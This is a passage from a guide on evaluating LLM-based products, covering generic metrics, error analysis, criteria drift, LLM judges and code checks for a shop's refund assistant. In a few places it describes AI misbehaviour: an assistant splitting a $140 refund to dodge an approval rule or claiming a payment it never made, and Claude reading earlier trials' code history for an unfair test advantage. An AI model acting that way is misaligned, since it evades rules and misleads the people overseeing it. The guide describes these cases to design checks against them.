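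On the short answers, ROUGE ranked Llama 4 first of the twelve models and Sonnet 4.6 last. The judge ranked Sonnet third and Llama ninth. Each question had a yes or no answer, so accuracy could also be checked without the judge. Sonnet got 81% of the questions right and Llama got 77%.

A metric can also correlate weakly with a judge's scores for individual outputs and still rank models in nearly the same order. BERTScore had a correlation of only 0.37 with the judge's scores for individual solutions to the published cases. Yet when Nagl and colleagues averaged the scores for each model and ranked the models, the rank correlation with the judge was 0.97. Averaging over hundreds of solutions removed most of the noise, and the remaining bias was too small to change the order much. The twelve models differed a lot in quality, so this doesn't show that BERTScore could choose between two similar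 prompts. A high correlation across outputs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing the right version.

A wrong choice of metric can affect the choice of tools as well. *The Illusion of Progress* compared several methods that try to detect hallucinations, using the Mistral model's answers to Google searches. With ROUGE labels as the standard, a method called eRank came first with an AUROC of 0.925, and another called semantic entropy had 0.836. With the LLM judge's labels, semantic entropy came first with 0.729 and eRank fell to 0.678. Perplexity, a third method, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. (The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower number. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.)

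### Optimising for the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen to generic metrics mildly or severely.

A generic metric misleads mildly when a developer uses it to pick the best of several options. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest helpfulness score. If the scores are normally distributed, the winner will score about 1.9 standard deviations above average. Part of that lead reflects real quality, and part comes from luck or an irrelevant trait that the metric rewards. If the correlation between score and quality across the prompts is 0.5, the winner's expected quality is only about 0.9 standard deviations above average, which is still an improvement but half as large as the score suggests.

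In the severe case, the developer finds changes that raise the score but lower quality. If the judge gives higher helpfulness scores for approving every refund, a developer who keeps trying to raise the score will eventually find a prompt that approves more refunds. The metric may have tracked quality well among the first few prompts, when none of them allowed forbidden refunds, but it no longer does for prompts the developer found by pushing the score up. OpenAI's 2025 withdrawal of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, described in a later section, may be an example from a real product.

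There is less direct evidence than one might expect that optimizing for a generic text metric makes a product worse. *The Illusion of Progress* comes closest, with an experiment that repeated sentences in the Mistral model's answers without changing their content. With more repetition, the measured success of hallucination detection against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on the Google searches. This is probably because padding lowers the ROUGE score, so more answers count as hallucinations, and many detection methods also respond to length. The experiment shows that someone could game the measurement, but it did not test whether trying to improve a product this way makes it worse.

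Optimising for a metric can also work. Ryan and colleagues fitted a set of metrics to an airline support agent, using records of which attempts at 25 tasks had succeeded. They then had software revise the agent's prompts to raise its scores on those metrics. The agent's success rate on 25 other tasks rose from 60% to 72%. When the software targeted actual success instead, the rate rose to 68%, and the gap between the two results is well within the margin of error. But these metrics were specific to the task and came from real successes and failures, and the software still had to discard two of the original five because their scores fell when success rose. The experiment gives little reason to expect a similar improvement from optimising for an off-the-shelf helpfulness score.

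### Are generic metrics worse than useless?

Some practitioners think developers should avoid generic metrics almost entirely. *Should I use "ready-to-use" evaluation metrics?* (2025), part of Husain and Shankar's collection of answers on hamel.dev, advises against them except for exploration, arguing that generic evaluations "waste time and create false confidence". *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, on the same site, calls generic metrics "worse than useless". *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (Husain, 2026) lists them as the first pitfall.

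Taken literally, "worse than useless" can't be true for an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable a metric is. Suppose they have to choose an action *a*, such as keeping or replacing a prompt, and can first look at a score *s*. If *U* is how well things turn out, then

Σₛ *P*(*s*) maxₐ E[*U* | *a*, *s*] ≥ maxₐ E[*U* | *a*]

The left side is the expected result of choosing the best action for each possible score, and the right side is the expected result of choosing without the score. The left side can't be smaller, because you can always choose the same action for every score. This assumes that looking at the score uses no resources and doesn't change how the system behaves.

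Real teams don't meet these conditions. Suppose a new prompt is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Shipping a better prompt is worth 1, shipping a worse one is worth −1, and keeping the old one is worth 0. If a metric identifies the better prompt with probability *r*, following it is worth *r* − 0.5 on average. A metric that is right 60% of the time is therefore slightly useful, with a value of 0.1. But if the developer believes it is right 90% of the time, they may not bother to read the replies, which would have given them the right answer 80% of the time and been worth 0.3. Relying on the metric then leaves them 0.2 worse off than reading the replies, even though it is better than always keeping the old prompt.

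If the metric is right only 40% of the time, following it is worth −0.1. A developer who knew this could do the opposite of what the score suggests and gain 0.1, so the harm comes from a mistaken belief about how good the metric is. Optimisation makes such mistakes more likely, since a metric that was right 60% of the time last month may be right only 40% of the time after weeks of tuning.

Generic metrics also take up time that a team could use to read conversations. Someone has to set up the metrics, watch the dashboard and explain small changes, such as a 0.02 drop in coherence. Some of these metrics measure faults that modern models rarely have. Yan estimates that he sees ungrammatical or incoherent text from a decent model in perhaps one output in 10,000, and he recommends not investing in evaluations of either.

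The case against generic metrics rests partly on experience and partly on data. The *Field Guide* draws on client work, such as a dashboard that a client proudly presented and teams that celebrated a 10% rise in their helpfulness score. This evidence deserves some weight because Husain and Shankar have seen many teams' work firsthand, but teams that hire consultants are probably not typical. Husain and Shankar also don't report how often a generic metric misled a team or how often one helped.

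Yan similarly writes that most off-the-shelf evaluations "barely correlate with application-specific performance" and don't separate good outputs from bad well enough to use in production. This is mainly a practitioner's judgement too, but he reports one relevant measurement. He tested a ready-made model for natural language inference on a public benchmark of factually inconsistent summaries, and its AUROC was 0.56, little better than chance. It reached 0.85 after he trained it further on similar data, including data from the same benchmark, so the method worked once the model had learned from examples of the task.

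Studies that compare metrics with human ratings mostly support checking a generic metric on your own outputs before trusting it. How well these metrics work varies enormously between domains, and you can't tell from a metric's name or formula where it will work. ROUGE, for example, did well on German exam solutions and poorly on short answers about the same law. There isn't good evidence that generic metrics are "worse than useless" or should never be used, since none of these studies followed teams to see whether those with generic metrics made worse decisions than those without.

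### Where generic metrics help

Generic metrics are most useful when they measure the property someone wants to know about. Similarity scores are a poor way to judge whether a reply is correct, but they suit a search for passages close to a question. A team can also label the page that answers each test question, then count how often that page is among the first five results. This formula is generic, but it uses labels specific to the team's task. For example, if a shop labels this year's return policy as the correct page, a search that returns last year's instead will score lower.

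The same goes for output diversity. If the shop uses a language model to write 200 test questions, the average pairwise similarity of the questions directly measures how repetitive they are. It doesn't measure whether they are realistic, so someone still has to read a few, because 200 unrelated pieces of nonsense would also have low similarity.

Translation is different because researchers have spent years comparing its metrics with human ratings. Yan's survey draws on the annual Workshop on Machine Translation, which ranks metrics by how well they match those ratings. BLEU was the most widely used metric but came last in 2022 and 2023. Yan recommends chrF, which compares short runs of characters, and models such as BLEURT and COMET, which are trained on human ratings of translations. COMETKiwi doesn't need a reference translation. These rankings are now a few years old, so it's worth checking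 the latest one. A metric that works on general translations could still miss a legal distinction like the one between an automobile and a vehicle.

Husain and Shankar make an exception for using a generic metric to decide which traces to read. If 5% of the assistant's replies fail, a developer who reads 100 random traces will find about five failures. If the 100 traces with the lowest faithfulness scores contain 20 failures, the developer will find four times as many by reading those instead. The score can be wrong about 80 of the 100 traces and still save time, because a person makes the final judgement. Reading some of the highest-scoring traces also helps, because a confident reply based on last year's policy page would be among them.

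The developer can't use this sample to estimate the failure rate because it isn't random. The unread traces may also contain failures. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 traces are failures and the developer finds 20 of them by reading 100 traces, the other 30 are among the 900 that nobody has read.

### How to check a score

A developer can find out in a day or so whether a generic metric works for their application. First, they take a sample of real outputs and have someone who knows the subject mark each one as good or bad without looking at the score. For the refund assistant, that person needs to know the return policy and the $100 rule. Husain suggests labelling 100 outputs. If the assistant rarely fails, a random 100 may contain only a few failures, so the developer should add labelled failures from other sources, such as complaints, until there are at least 20.

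Then the developer calculates the score for each output and checks whether the good outputs score higher. With 80 good replies and 20 bad ones, there are 1,600 pairs of one good and one bad reply. If the good reply has the higher score in 960 of them, the AUROC is 0.60, and the metric isn't much use for this purpose. A high AUROC is encouraging, but Yan recommends plotting the scores of the good and bad outputs as well. If most of the scores lie close together, a small error in the pass mark can change the results a lot.

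If the scores do separate failures from good replies, the developer can choose a pass mark on half of the sample and test it on the other half. Choosing and testing on the same outputs would make the metric look better than it is. The important results are the share of failures that the metric flags and the share of good replies that it passes. Both will be uncertain with a sample this small. If the metric flags eight of the ten failures in the second half, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of failures flagged runs from 49% to 94%.

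Editing a few replies by hand is even quicker and follows the same idea as the tests by Ryan and colleagues. The developer changes "30 days" to "90 days" in 30 good replies and scores them again, then rewords the original replies without changing the facts and scores those too. The factual error should lower the score much more than the rewording. ROUGE would fail this test, since it scored the 90-day reply far above a correct paraphrase.

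Before using the score to choose between prompts, the developer should also test it on two versions of the assistant when they already know which is better, such as one with the $100 rule in its prompt and one without. If labelled conversations show that the version with the rule makes far fewer forbidden refunds, but the version without it scores higher, the developer shouldn't use that score to decide which version to ship.

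## How does a team find out what to measure?

*Evals* (2024), a set of notes from Husain's office hours, describes a developer, Ali, who didn't know which of his app's many parts to evaluate. The app sends text messages to people who look after family members such as elderly parents or disabled children. Ali had begun with unit tests and Microsoft's ready-made scores for coherence, fluency and relevance.

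Husain advised Ali to start with a spreadsheet of real conversations and write down the main problem in each. In one sample row, the app suggests respite care (a break for the carer) without acknowledging that it discussed the idea with the user last week. In another, it offers practical tips but misses the user's anxiety. Both replies could get full marks for coherence and fluency. The rows only illustrate the format, and nothing in the notes shows whether the advice worked for Ali, so the case is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the advice solves it.

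### Error analysis step by step

Practitioners call this procedure error analysis. In Husain and Shankar's current version, described on hamel.dev, the team gathers about 100 traces that cover different users and tasks. It needs full traces because someone who reads only a reply with the wrong return limit can't tell that the search found last year's policy page.

Someone who knows the product then reads the traces and writes a free-form note on anything that makes the assistant less useful. This is called open coding, and the reader has no list of categories yet. Husain and Shankar suggest noting only the first thing that goes wrong in each trace, because early mistakes tend to cause later ones. If the refund assistant finds the old policy page, states the wrong limit and then refuses a valid return, the reader notes only the old page. The notes should include faults that have nothing to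 do with the model, such as a missing tracking link that the software has no way to fetch. The reader leaves the causes for later in order to get through more traces.

The team then groups the notes into failure modes, a step called axial coding. For example, "said 14 days", "old limit again" and "quoted last year's page" all go under "gives an outdated return limit". A group is useful if the failures in it need the same fix. A language model can propose the groups, but a person has to check them. In an example from hamel.dev, a model might file "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as "login issues", though the first is a stability problem and the second a speed problem.

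Finally, the team counts the traces in each group. Suppose the refund developer reads 100 of last month's conversations, chosen at random, and finds a problem in 28:

| Failure mode | Traces | Likely fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers without asking when the customer bought the item | 11 | One more line in the prompt |
| Forgets an earlier message, such as that the item was a gift | 6 | Unclear |
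| Gives last year's 14-day limit | 4 | Delete the old page |
| Promises a return label that the software can't send | 3 | Build the feature |
| Pays out more than $100 without an employee | 2 | Block such payments in the refund tool |
| Sounds curt | 1 | Adjust the prompt |
| Replies in the wrong language | 1 | Adjust the prompt |

Before reading the conversations, the developer had planned to track tone and faithfulness. Tone is the problem in only one conversation. The four replies that repeat the outdated 14-day limit would pass a faithfulness check, because the limit comes from the retrieved page. Adding one sentence to the prompt would probably fix the most common failure, and deleting a file would fix the outdated limit. Husain and Shankar recommend automated evaluators only for failures that persist after such easy fixes, so the forgotten messages are the best candidate here.

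The order of work depends on more than the counts. The two forbidden refunds come first because the shop's rule allows none. The counts are also rough. The 95% Wilson interval is 6% to 19% of conversations for the most common failure and 3% to 12% for the second most common, so their true order could be reversed.

*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* describes how Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry, found out what to measure. Its team wrote notes on dozens of conversations, had a language model group them, and found that three issues accounted for over 60% of all problems. One issue was handling dates, such as when a user asked for a tour "two weeks from now". A generic score would not have shown this. The team wrote tests for such requests and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. If the team tuned the assistant on the same requests that it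 tested, the rate in live use is probably somewhat lower, but a gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Where the method comes from

Error analysis borrows its steps from grounded theory, a social research method from a 1967 book by Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers label incidents in their data, such as passages from interviews, without setting out to test a hypothesis. They group the labels into categories, keep revising the categories as they compare them with new data, and then combine them into a theory of what is going on. Product teams usually skip the theory and count how often each category occurs, because they have to choose what to fix.

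Teams can also take their stopping rule from grounded theory, in which researchers stop at theoretical saturation, the point where new data no longer add categories or change the existing ones. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of hidden failures in code repairs by AI agents, made this rule precise by stopping after two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new codes. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 traces and continuing as long as the reader is still learning something.

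Saturation comes much sooner for common problems than for rare ones. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), frequent responses had all appeared within 20 to 30 interviews, but some more scattered topics took all 99. The Good–Turing estimate, a formula from statistics, gives a rough idea of what a reader has missed. In a random sample, the chance that the next trace will show a new failure mode is about

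number of failure modes seen exactly once / number of traces read

The refund developer has seen two failure modes once each in 100 traces, so roughly 2% of conversations contain a failure that isn't in the table. If the shop has 1,000 refund conversations a month, about 20 would contain such a failure. Whether the developer should read more traces depends on how bad those 20 could be.

### How much of the reading can a model do?

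Husain and Shankar want a person to read at least the first 30 traces before an AI agent suggests anything. They worry that early suggestions would bias the person, and that the agent would miss problems that depend on knowing the product. After this first reading, the agent searches the remaining traces for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Other researchers have the model do more of the work. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote the first descriptions and labels for 1,000 errors, while people reviewed every change it proposed and did the final grouping. Lu and colleagues automated the whole procedure. They ran their system on agent traces from three benchmarks for which experts had already listed failure types, and reported that it recovered 74% to 91% of those types. It also found types missing from the experts' lists, such as an agent announcing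 a change of plan and never carrying it out.

That is impressive, but the system's results for individual traces were less consistent. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general-purpose assistants, its categories covered the experts' explanation of what went wrong in only 58% of traces. Another language model judged whether the categories matched, so these figures also contain errors. A model may also stop finding new codes too soon. In the mental health study, an off-the-shelf model found none after 15 interviews, while the human coders were still finding some.

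*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) tried out language models and warned that people who skip the manual coding don't get to know their data. A comparison of lists doesn't capture this further drawback.

In the refund example, the developer who reads the traces is also working out what the shop wants from its assistant, and a model can't do that for the shop. The number 30 is a rule of thumb, but this is a good reason to set some number.

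### Criteria drift

The refund developer came to reject the phrase "about a month" after reading many replies. This change is an example of criteria drift. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine people use a tool called EvalGen. EvalGen suggests criteria based on a developer's prompt and writes several possible checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match the grades.

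All the participants had experience building applications on language models, and they had up to 40 minutes. Most worked on the task the researchers supplied, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, started with the rule that every entity must be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. One of them twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades.

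The hashtag rule turned out to be ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only the second person's grades. Both readings are reasonable, but few people would think to choose between them before seeing such a tweet.

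Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged outputs, and they doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. A study of nine people in one short session can't establish that much. The participants were also new to the task, so some of the drift in their criteria may have come from learning it. But the study does show that experienced developers can write a rule that looks clear and change their minds about it within an hour.

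A later study partly confirms this. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for replies to questions in their area. They did this first after reading only the question, and again after reading three models' replies. Both the professionals and the service users added criteria in response to errors and gaps. One dietitian added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a reply recommended them.

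After reading the replies, experts, lay users and language models also all began to ask for features that the replies already had, such as bulleted lists. The dietitians wrote no criteria about ease of understanding before they saw any replies, but an average of 4.2 afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether some criteria drift is overfitting, with people adapting their standards to whatever the model produces. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output. Their study had no group that spent the extra time thinking without reading replies, so it can't separate overfitting from the effect of more time to think.

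Some apparent drift may be inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than 4.4 points could be distinguished from random variation. Yet the weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't detectably change. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like people applying a fairly stable standard unreliably than like a standard moving in one direction.

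In practice, a team can tell a better criterion from inconsistent grading by whether it can explain what changed. If the refund developer now fails answers that say "about a month" because customers have missed the deadline by a day, the new criterion is better and belongs in the written rules. If the developer can't give a reason, they may just be grading more strictly that day.

Close reading is therefore part of systematic measurement. A team that fixes all its criteria in advance will measure only what it could imagine, however precisely. Husain and Shankar warn that a detailed rubric can make reviewers concentrate on its items and overlook everything else. The shop can still follow the advice to have experts write criteria first. It can write down the return limit and the $100 rule, set the list aside while someone reads the traces with an open mind, and then revise the list.

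### Which traces to read

The way a team picks its traces affects which failures it finds:

| Selection | Finds | Tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Common failures, and how common they are | Rare failures, if the batch is small |
| Some from each cluster of similar traces | Problems with unusual requests | Differences that the clustering ignores |
| Extreme values, such as the longest traces | Conversations that went round in circles | Short, confident, wrong replies |
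| Complaints from users | Failures that annoy people | Failures that users don't notice or don't mind |
| Flags from a classifier | More examples of a known failure | Failures that nobody has thought of |

A team can start with complaints, which come with real examples, but Anthropic points out that they are sparse, lean towards severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. Complaints would also miss some of the shop's errors. A customer who gets $140 back without an employee's approval has no reason to complain, and one who is wrongly told that the limit is 14 days may believe it.

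Clusters help a reader find more kinds of failure, but they distort the counts. In the earlier example, 80% of conversations fail 1% of the time and the other 20% fail 30% of the time. If the developer reads 50 of each kind, they should expect 15 or 16 failures in 100 traces, although the true rate is 6.8%. The shop knows how large each cluster is, so the developer can correct for this by weighting the two failure rates by 80% and 20%.

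The procedure Husain and Shankar now recommend has the same problem. The agent picks a varied pool and then looks for more examples of failures the reader has already described, so the counts partly reflect what the agent searched for. A team can use the results to list the kinds of failure, but not to estimate how often each one occurs. Husain and Shankar recommend keeping some random traces in every batch to catch failures that the other signals miss, and a team could estimate frequencies from those alone.

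A team can count some failures completely from existing records, without sampling conversations. For example, the shop can search its order database for every refund above $100 that has no employee's approval. A team should look for such records before it trains people or models to recognise a failure in conversations.

Husain and Shankar suggest repeating the reading regularly, with at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and after any large change to the prompt, model or features.

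### When there are no real conversations

A product that hasn't launched has no traces to read, but a language model can write inputs for it. A model that is simply asked for test questions tends to produce bland and repetitive ones. Husain and Shankar recommend first choosing a few dimensions along which real requests vary. For the refund assistant, these could be the reason for the return, the customer's mood and whether they give the purchase date. The developer writes about 20 combinations by hand, has a model add more, and then uses a separate prompt to turn each combination into a question.

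The model should write only the customer's questions, which the developer then runs through the actual assistant to get real replies. Each question also has to create the situation it is meant to test. According to the *Field Guide*, Rechat, a company with an assistant for estate agents, based its test queries on actual listings. A query meant to test what happens when no home matches should return no homes.

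Invented inputs are also useful after launch for testing known failures that rarely come up. If only a few customers a month ask for refunds close to $100, the developer can generate 50 such requests, including some for $140 split into two payments of $70.

Invented requests can't show how often a failure happens in real use, because the developer decides how many of each kind to include. If half the requests involve gifts, the results describe a shop where half the customers are returning gifts. Adjusting the proportions once real data arrive solves only part of the problem, because the invented requests may also be too easy. A model asked to write a customer's question about a gift will probably state clearly that the jacket was a gift, whereas a real customer may have mentioned it five messages earlier. Husain and Shankar also warn against relying on synthetic data for specialised documents,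 such as legal filings and medical records, and for languages that models know poorly.

### Who should judge?

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend that one subject expert listen to others but have the final say on what counts as good. They call this person a "benevolent dictator". At the shop, it might be the head of customer service. Using one judge saves time and money, and the team doesn't have to negotiate every verdict.

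A company that works in several countries or fields may need more than one. In that case, the judges should label the same traces independently, and the team should measure how far they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, two raters classified 35 suspected failures as real, partly real or false alarms. They agreed on 28, or 80%, and would have agreed on 45% by chance, so kappa is 0.63.

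The correction matters most when failures are rare. Suppose two employees grade the same 100 replies and each fail five, with only two in common. They agree on 94% of the replies, but kappa is only 0.37. The shop wants to find the failures, and the employees disagree on six of the eight replies that at least one of them failed.

Disagreements are useful if the judges work out what caused them. Husain and Shankar suggest asking which part of the rubric led to the different verdicts, adding a rule or an example that settles the case, and relabelling the affected traces. If the judges still disagree, the expert decides and records the reason.

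A single expert's standard leaves things out, and kappa can't detect what is missing. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, the dietitians set precise limits for sugar and fibre and ruled out unsafe diets. The lay users wrote nothing about the safety of diets, but they asked whether the food was within their budget and whether the layout made the advice easy to follow. The head of customer service would catch a wrong return limit but might not notice that a customer couldn't find the limit in a long paragraph. With one judge, the team also can't tell whether the standard is consistent unless the judge regrades some old traces without seeing the first verdicts.

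A reasonable compromise is to let one expert set the standard, have a second person label a small share of the traces independently, and ask a few customers what they found confusing. Language models are a weaker source of criteria. In a study by Szymanski and colleagues, the criteria that models wrote mostly restated the question or the reply, and sometimes contradicted the experts. One model's criteria required replies to explain the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. The models were from 2024 or earlier and had only a basic prompt, so current ones may do better.

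### Before or after the first failures?

Husain and Shankar advise against eval-driven development, in which a team writes its evaluators before it builds a feature. They argue that a language model can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to predict which will matter, so the team would waste effort on imagined failures. But Anthropic recommends the practice, arguing that two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas of how the agent should handle unusual cases, and that writing tests forces them to decide. It also warns that a team that waits too long will have to reverse-engineer its criteria from a live system.

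The two positions are more similar than they first appear. Husain and Shankar make an exception for specific constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor. Anthropic suggests drawing the first tasks from real failures where possible. It first quickly improved its own coding agent, Claude Code, using feedback from employees and users, then added evals for narrow behaviors such as concision, and later for broader ones such as over-engineering.

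The remaining dispute is about whether a team can recognise success before it has seen any attempts, and often it can. The shop knew about the $100 rule before it had an assistant, so it can test that rule without error analysis. A team can also write tests in advance for a planned ability if the result can be checked. If the shop wants the assistant to arrange exchanges, it can write 20 requests now and check whether the right exchange appears in the order database, even if the current model fails nearly all of them. Anthropic uses tests like these for abilities it thinks future models may have, since rerunning them on a new model quickly shows which abilities it has gained. Some of the 20 requests should be ones the assistant ought to refuse, or the developer may end up with an assistant that grants every exchange request.

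Criteria for the conversation itself are harder to guess in advance. The shop could have guessed that customers want clear and friendly replies, but probably not that the assistant's most common fault would be failing to ask when they bought the item. For these criteria, the evidence on criteria drift favours waiting for traces before writing tests, though neither side has compared teams that wrote their tests early with teams that wrote them late. A test written before the first traces should be easy to change, because two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted to relax even the simple rule about proper nouns.

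## How is a task-specific evaluator built and checked?

Once the team has named a failure mode through error analysis, it needs a way to detect it in the next thousand conversations. Code can inspect the reply or the final state of the shop's systems, and an LLM judge or a person can read the conversation.

The costs differ enormously. Code needs no human labels, runs almost instantly and gives the same verdict every time. By the estimate on hamel.dev, an LLM judge takes more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so Husain and Shankar reserve judges for failures that a simple rule can't identify. Anthropic likewise recommends code where possible and LLM judges where necessary, with people mostly checking the judges. For the failures that the refund developer found, the choices might look like this:

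| Failure mode | Cheapest adequate check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays out more than $100 without an employee | Final state: compare payments with approvals | Needs a test copy of the database |
| Gives last year's 14-day limit | Assertion: search the reply for "14 days" | Misses "two weeks" and flags "your money will arrive within 14 days" |
| Replies in the wrong language | Assertion: run language-detection software | Unreliable on very short replies |
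| Forgets an earlier message | LLM judge | Needs labels and makes errors of its own |
| Sounds curt | Human review | Slow, but one case in 100 doesn't justify building a judge |

The search for "14 days" is crude, but it may be good enough. Once the developer has deleted the old policy page, the search should flag few replies, and a person can read those.

If the assistant is supposed to take an action, checking the final state is usually better than checking the text. For a valid $60 refund, the test can check that the database contains exactly one $60 payment to the right customer. No payment would mean the assistant only claimed to have paid, and two would mean it paid twice.

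Anthropic advises against testing for an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't expect. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. But a test must check the order of steps when a rule requires one. For example, the shop's employee has to approve a large refund before the assistant pays it.

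### An assertion for the $100 rule

In Python, a check of the $100 rule could look like this:

```python
def check_approval(db, request_id):
    payments = db.payments(request_id)   # oldest first
    total = sum(p.amount for p in payments)
    if total > 100:
        approval = db.approval(request_id)
        assert approval is not None, "no employee approved this"
        assert approval.amount >= total, "paid more than approved"
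        assert approval.time < payments[0].time, "paid too early"
```

The code adds up the payments, so an assistant can't get around the rule by splitting $140 into two payments of $70. Writing the code also forces the shop to decide whether a customer who returns a $70 lamp on Monday and $70 shoes on Thursday has made one request or two.

An assistant that never pays anyone would pass this check every time. The developer therefore also needs to test that the assistant acts when it should, such as whether a valid $60 refund arrives and whether a $140 request appears in the employees' queue. Each test should start with a fresh copy of the database, because a payment left over from the last run could make a failed refund look successful. Similarly, in Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking at the history of code changes from earlier trials.

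A code-based evaluator needs a few tests of its own. Husain and Shankar recommend at least one example that should pass and one that should fail for every condition, plus the important unusual cases. The tests here should include a refund of exactly $100.

### A judge for one failure

No simple rule can tell whether the assistant forgot an earlier message, because that depends on what the messages mean. The developer could give an LLM judge the conversation and this prompt:

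> Decide whether the shop's assistant forgot or ignored something the customer had already said.
>
> Answer FAIL if the assistant asks for information the customer has already given, or if an earlier message should have changed its answer and didn't. Otherwise, answer PASS. Ignore tone, length and whether the return policy is correct.
>
> Example of FAIL: A customer mentions that her jacket was a gift. Four messages later, the assistant tells her the refund will go to the card she paid with.
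>
> Example of PASS: A customer gives two different purchase dates, and the assistant asks which one is right.
>
> First quote the earlier message that matters most and explain your decision in one or two sentences. Then write PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN. Use UNKNOWN only if part of the conversation is missing.

The prompt covers one failure because, according to Husain and Shankar, the most common mistake is using one judge to catch many kinds of error. It omits the return policy and the log of tool calls because irrelevant context can make a judge worse. A developer unsure whether the judge needs a piece of context can remove it and see whether the judge's agreement with people changes. Husain and Shankar suggest starting with a powerful model, then trying cheaper ones once the prompt works.

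The UNKNOWN option follows Anthropic's advice to give the judge an alternative to inventing an answer when it lacks information. The developer should count UNKNOWN verdicts separately. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of LLM judges, lets them answer 0, 0.5 or 1. When it converted each 0.5 into whichever of 0 and 1 was correct, judges that often answered 0.5 got inflated scores, and the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.03). *AgentJudgeBench* concludes that judges should keep the middle option, but the result is better evidence against counting uncertain verdicts as correct, which would distort the ranking even if those verdicts contained no information.

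### Pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 5?

Husain and Shankar want every check to end in pass or fail. On a scale from 1 to 5, people disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and they often choose the middle to avoid a hard decision. Pass/fail labels are also faster to assign and easier to act on. If the assistant forgets an earlier message in 6% of conversations, the developer can read those conversations.

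They also argue that scales need larger samples than pass/fail grades to detect a difference, but this is true only when people use the scales so inconsistently that the noise outweighs the extra detail. If quality were normally distributed and people graded it perfectly, converting the grades to pass and fail at the median would lose information, and detecting a small improvement would take about 57% more replies (π/2 times as many).

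A stronger argument for pass/fail grading is that the judge is easier to check. A pass/fail judge has two error rates, one for failures and one for good replies. A judge that grades from 1 to 5 has 20, because each of the five grades can be mistaken for any of the other four. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a judge that avoids extremes when it grades 1,000 papers on a six-point scale. The judge gave about 312 "weak accepts" when the true number was 250, and 40 "strong rejects" when the true number was 50. Correcting for all its error rates, estimated from 200 labelled papers, brought these counts to 265 and 54, but the method needs enough labelled examples of every grade.

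The best argument for scales is that some failing outputs are better than others. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund is clearly better than one that fails immediately. The shop can record this difference with three pass/fail checks, one for each part. Such checks work less well for a quality with no obvious parts, such as how comforting a reply to a bereaved customer is, so the team may need a scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language models agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

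The person and the judge can also use different formats. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) takes numerical scores from a judge and uses human labels to learn what each score means. On 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, this method used human labels substantially more efficiently than reducing the scores to yes or no and correcting for the judge's errors. The yes/no method was more robust when the team couldn't control which examples had labels. Pass/fail is still the better default for the people at the shop, but a team with a good random sample of labels could ask its judge for a probability of failure.

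### Testing the judge against people

A judge's verdicts are only useful if they match those of someone whose standard the team trusts. At the shop, this is the head of customer service. Husain and Shankar advise collecting 100 to 200 of this person's labels for each failure mode and dividing them into three sets:

- **Training set (10–20%):** the developer can put these examples in the judge's prompt.
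- **Development set (40–45%):** the developer compares the judge's verdicts with the labels, reads the disagreements and revises the prompt.
- **Test set (40–45%):** the developer doesn't use these examples until the prompt is final.

The test set has to stay separate because each revision fits the judge's prompt a little more closely to the development examples. If the judge fails the final test and the developer revises the prompt again, the next test needs new examples.

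Husain and Shankar also suggest 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in each of the development and test sets. Even the minimum comes to 120 labels before any training examples, so a team should plan for closer to 200 labels than 100.

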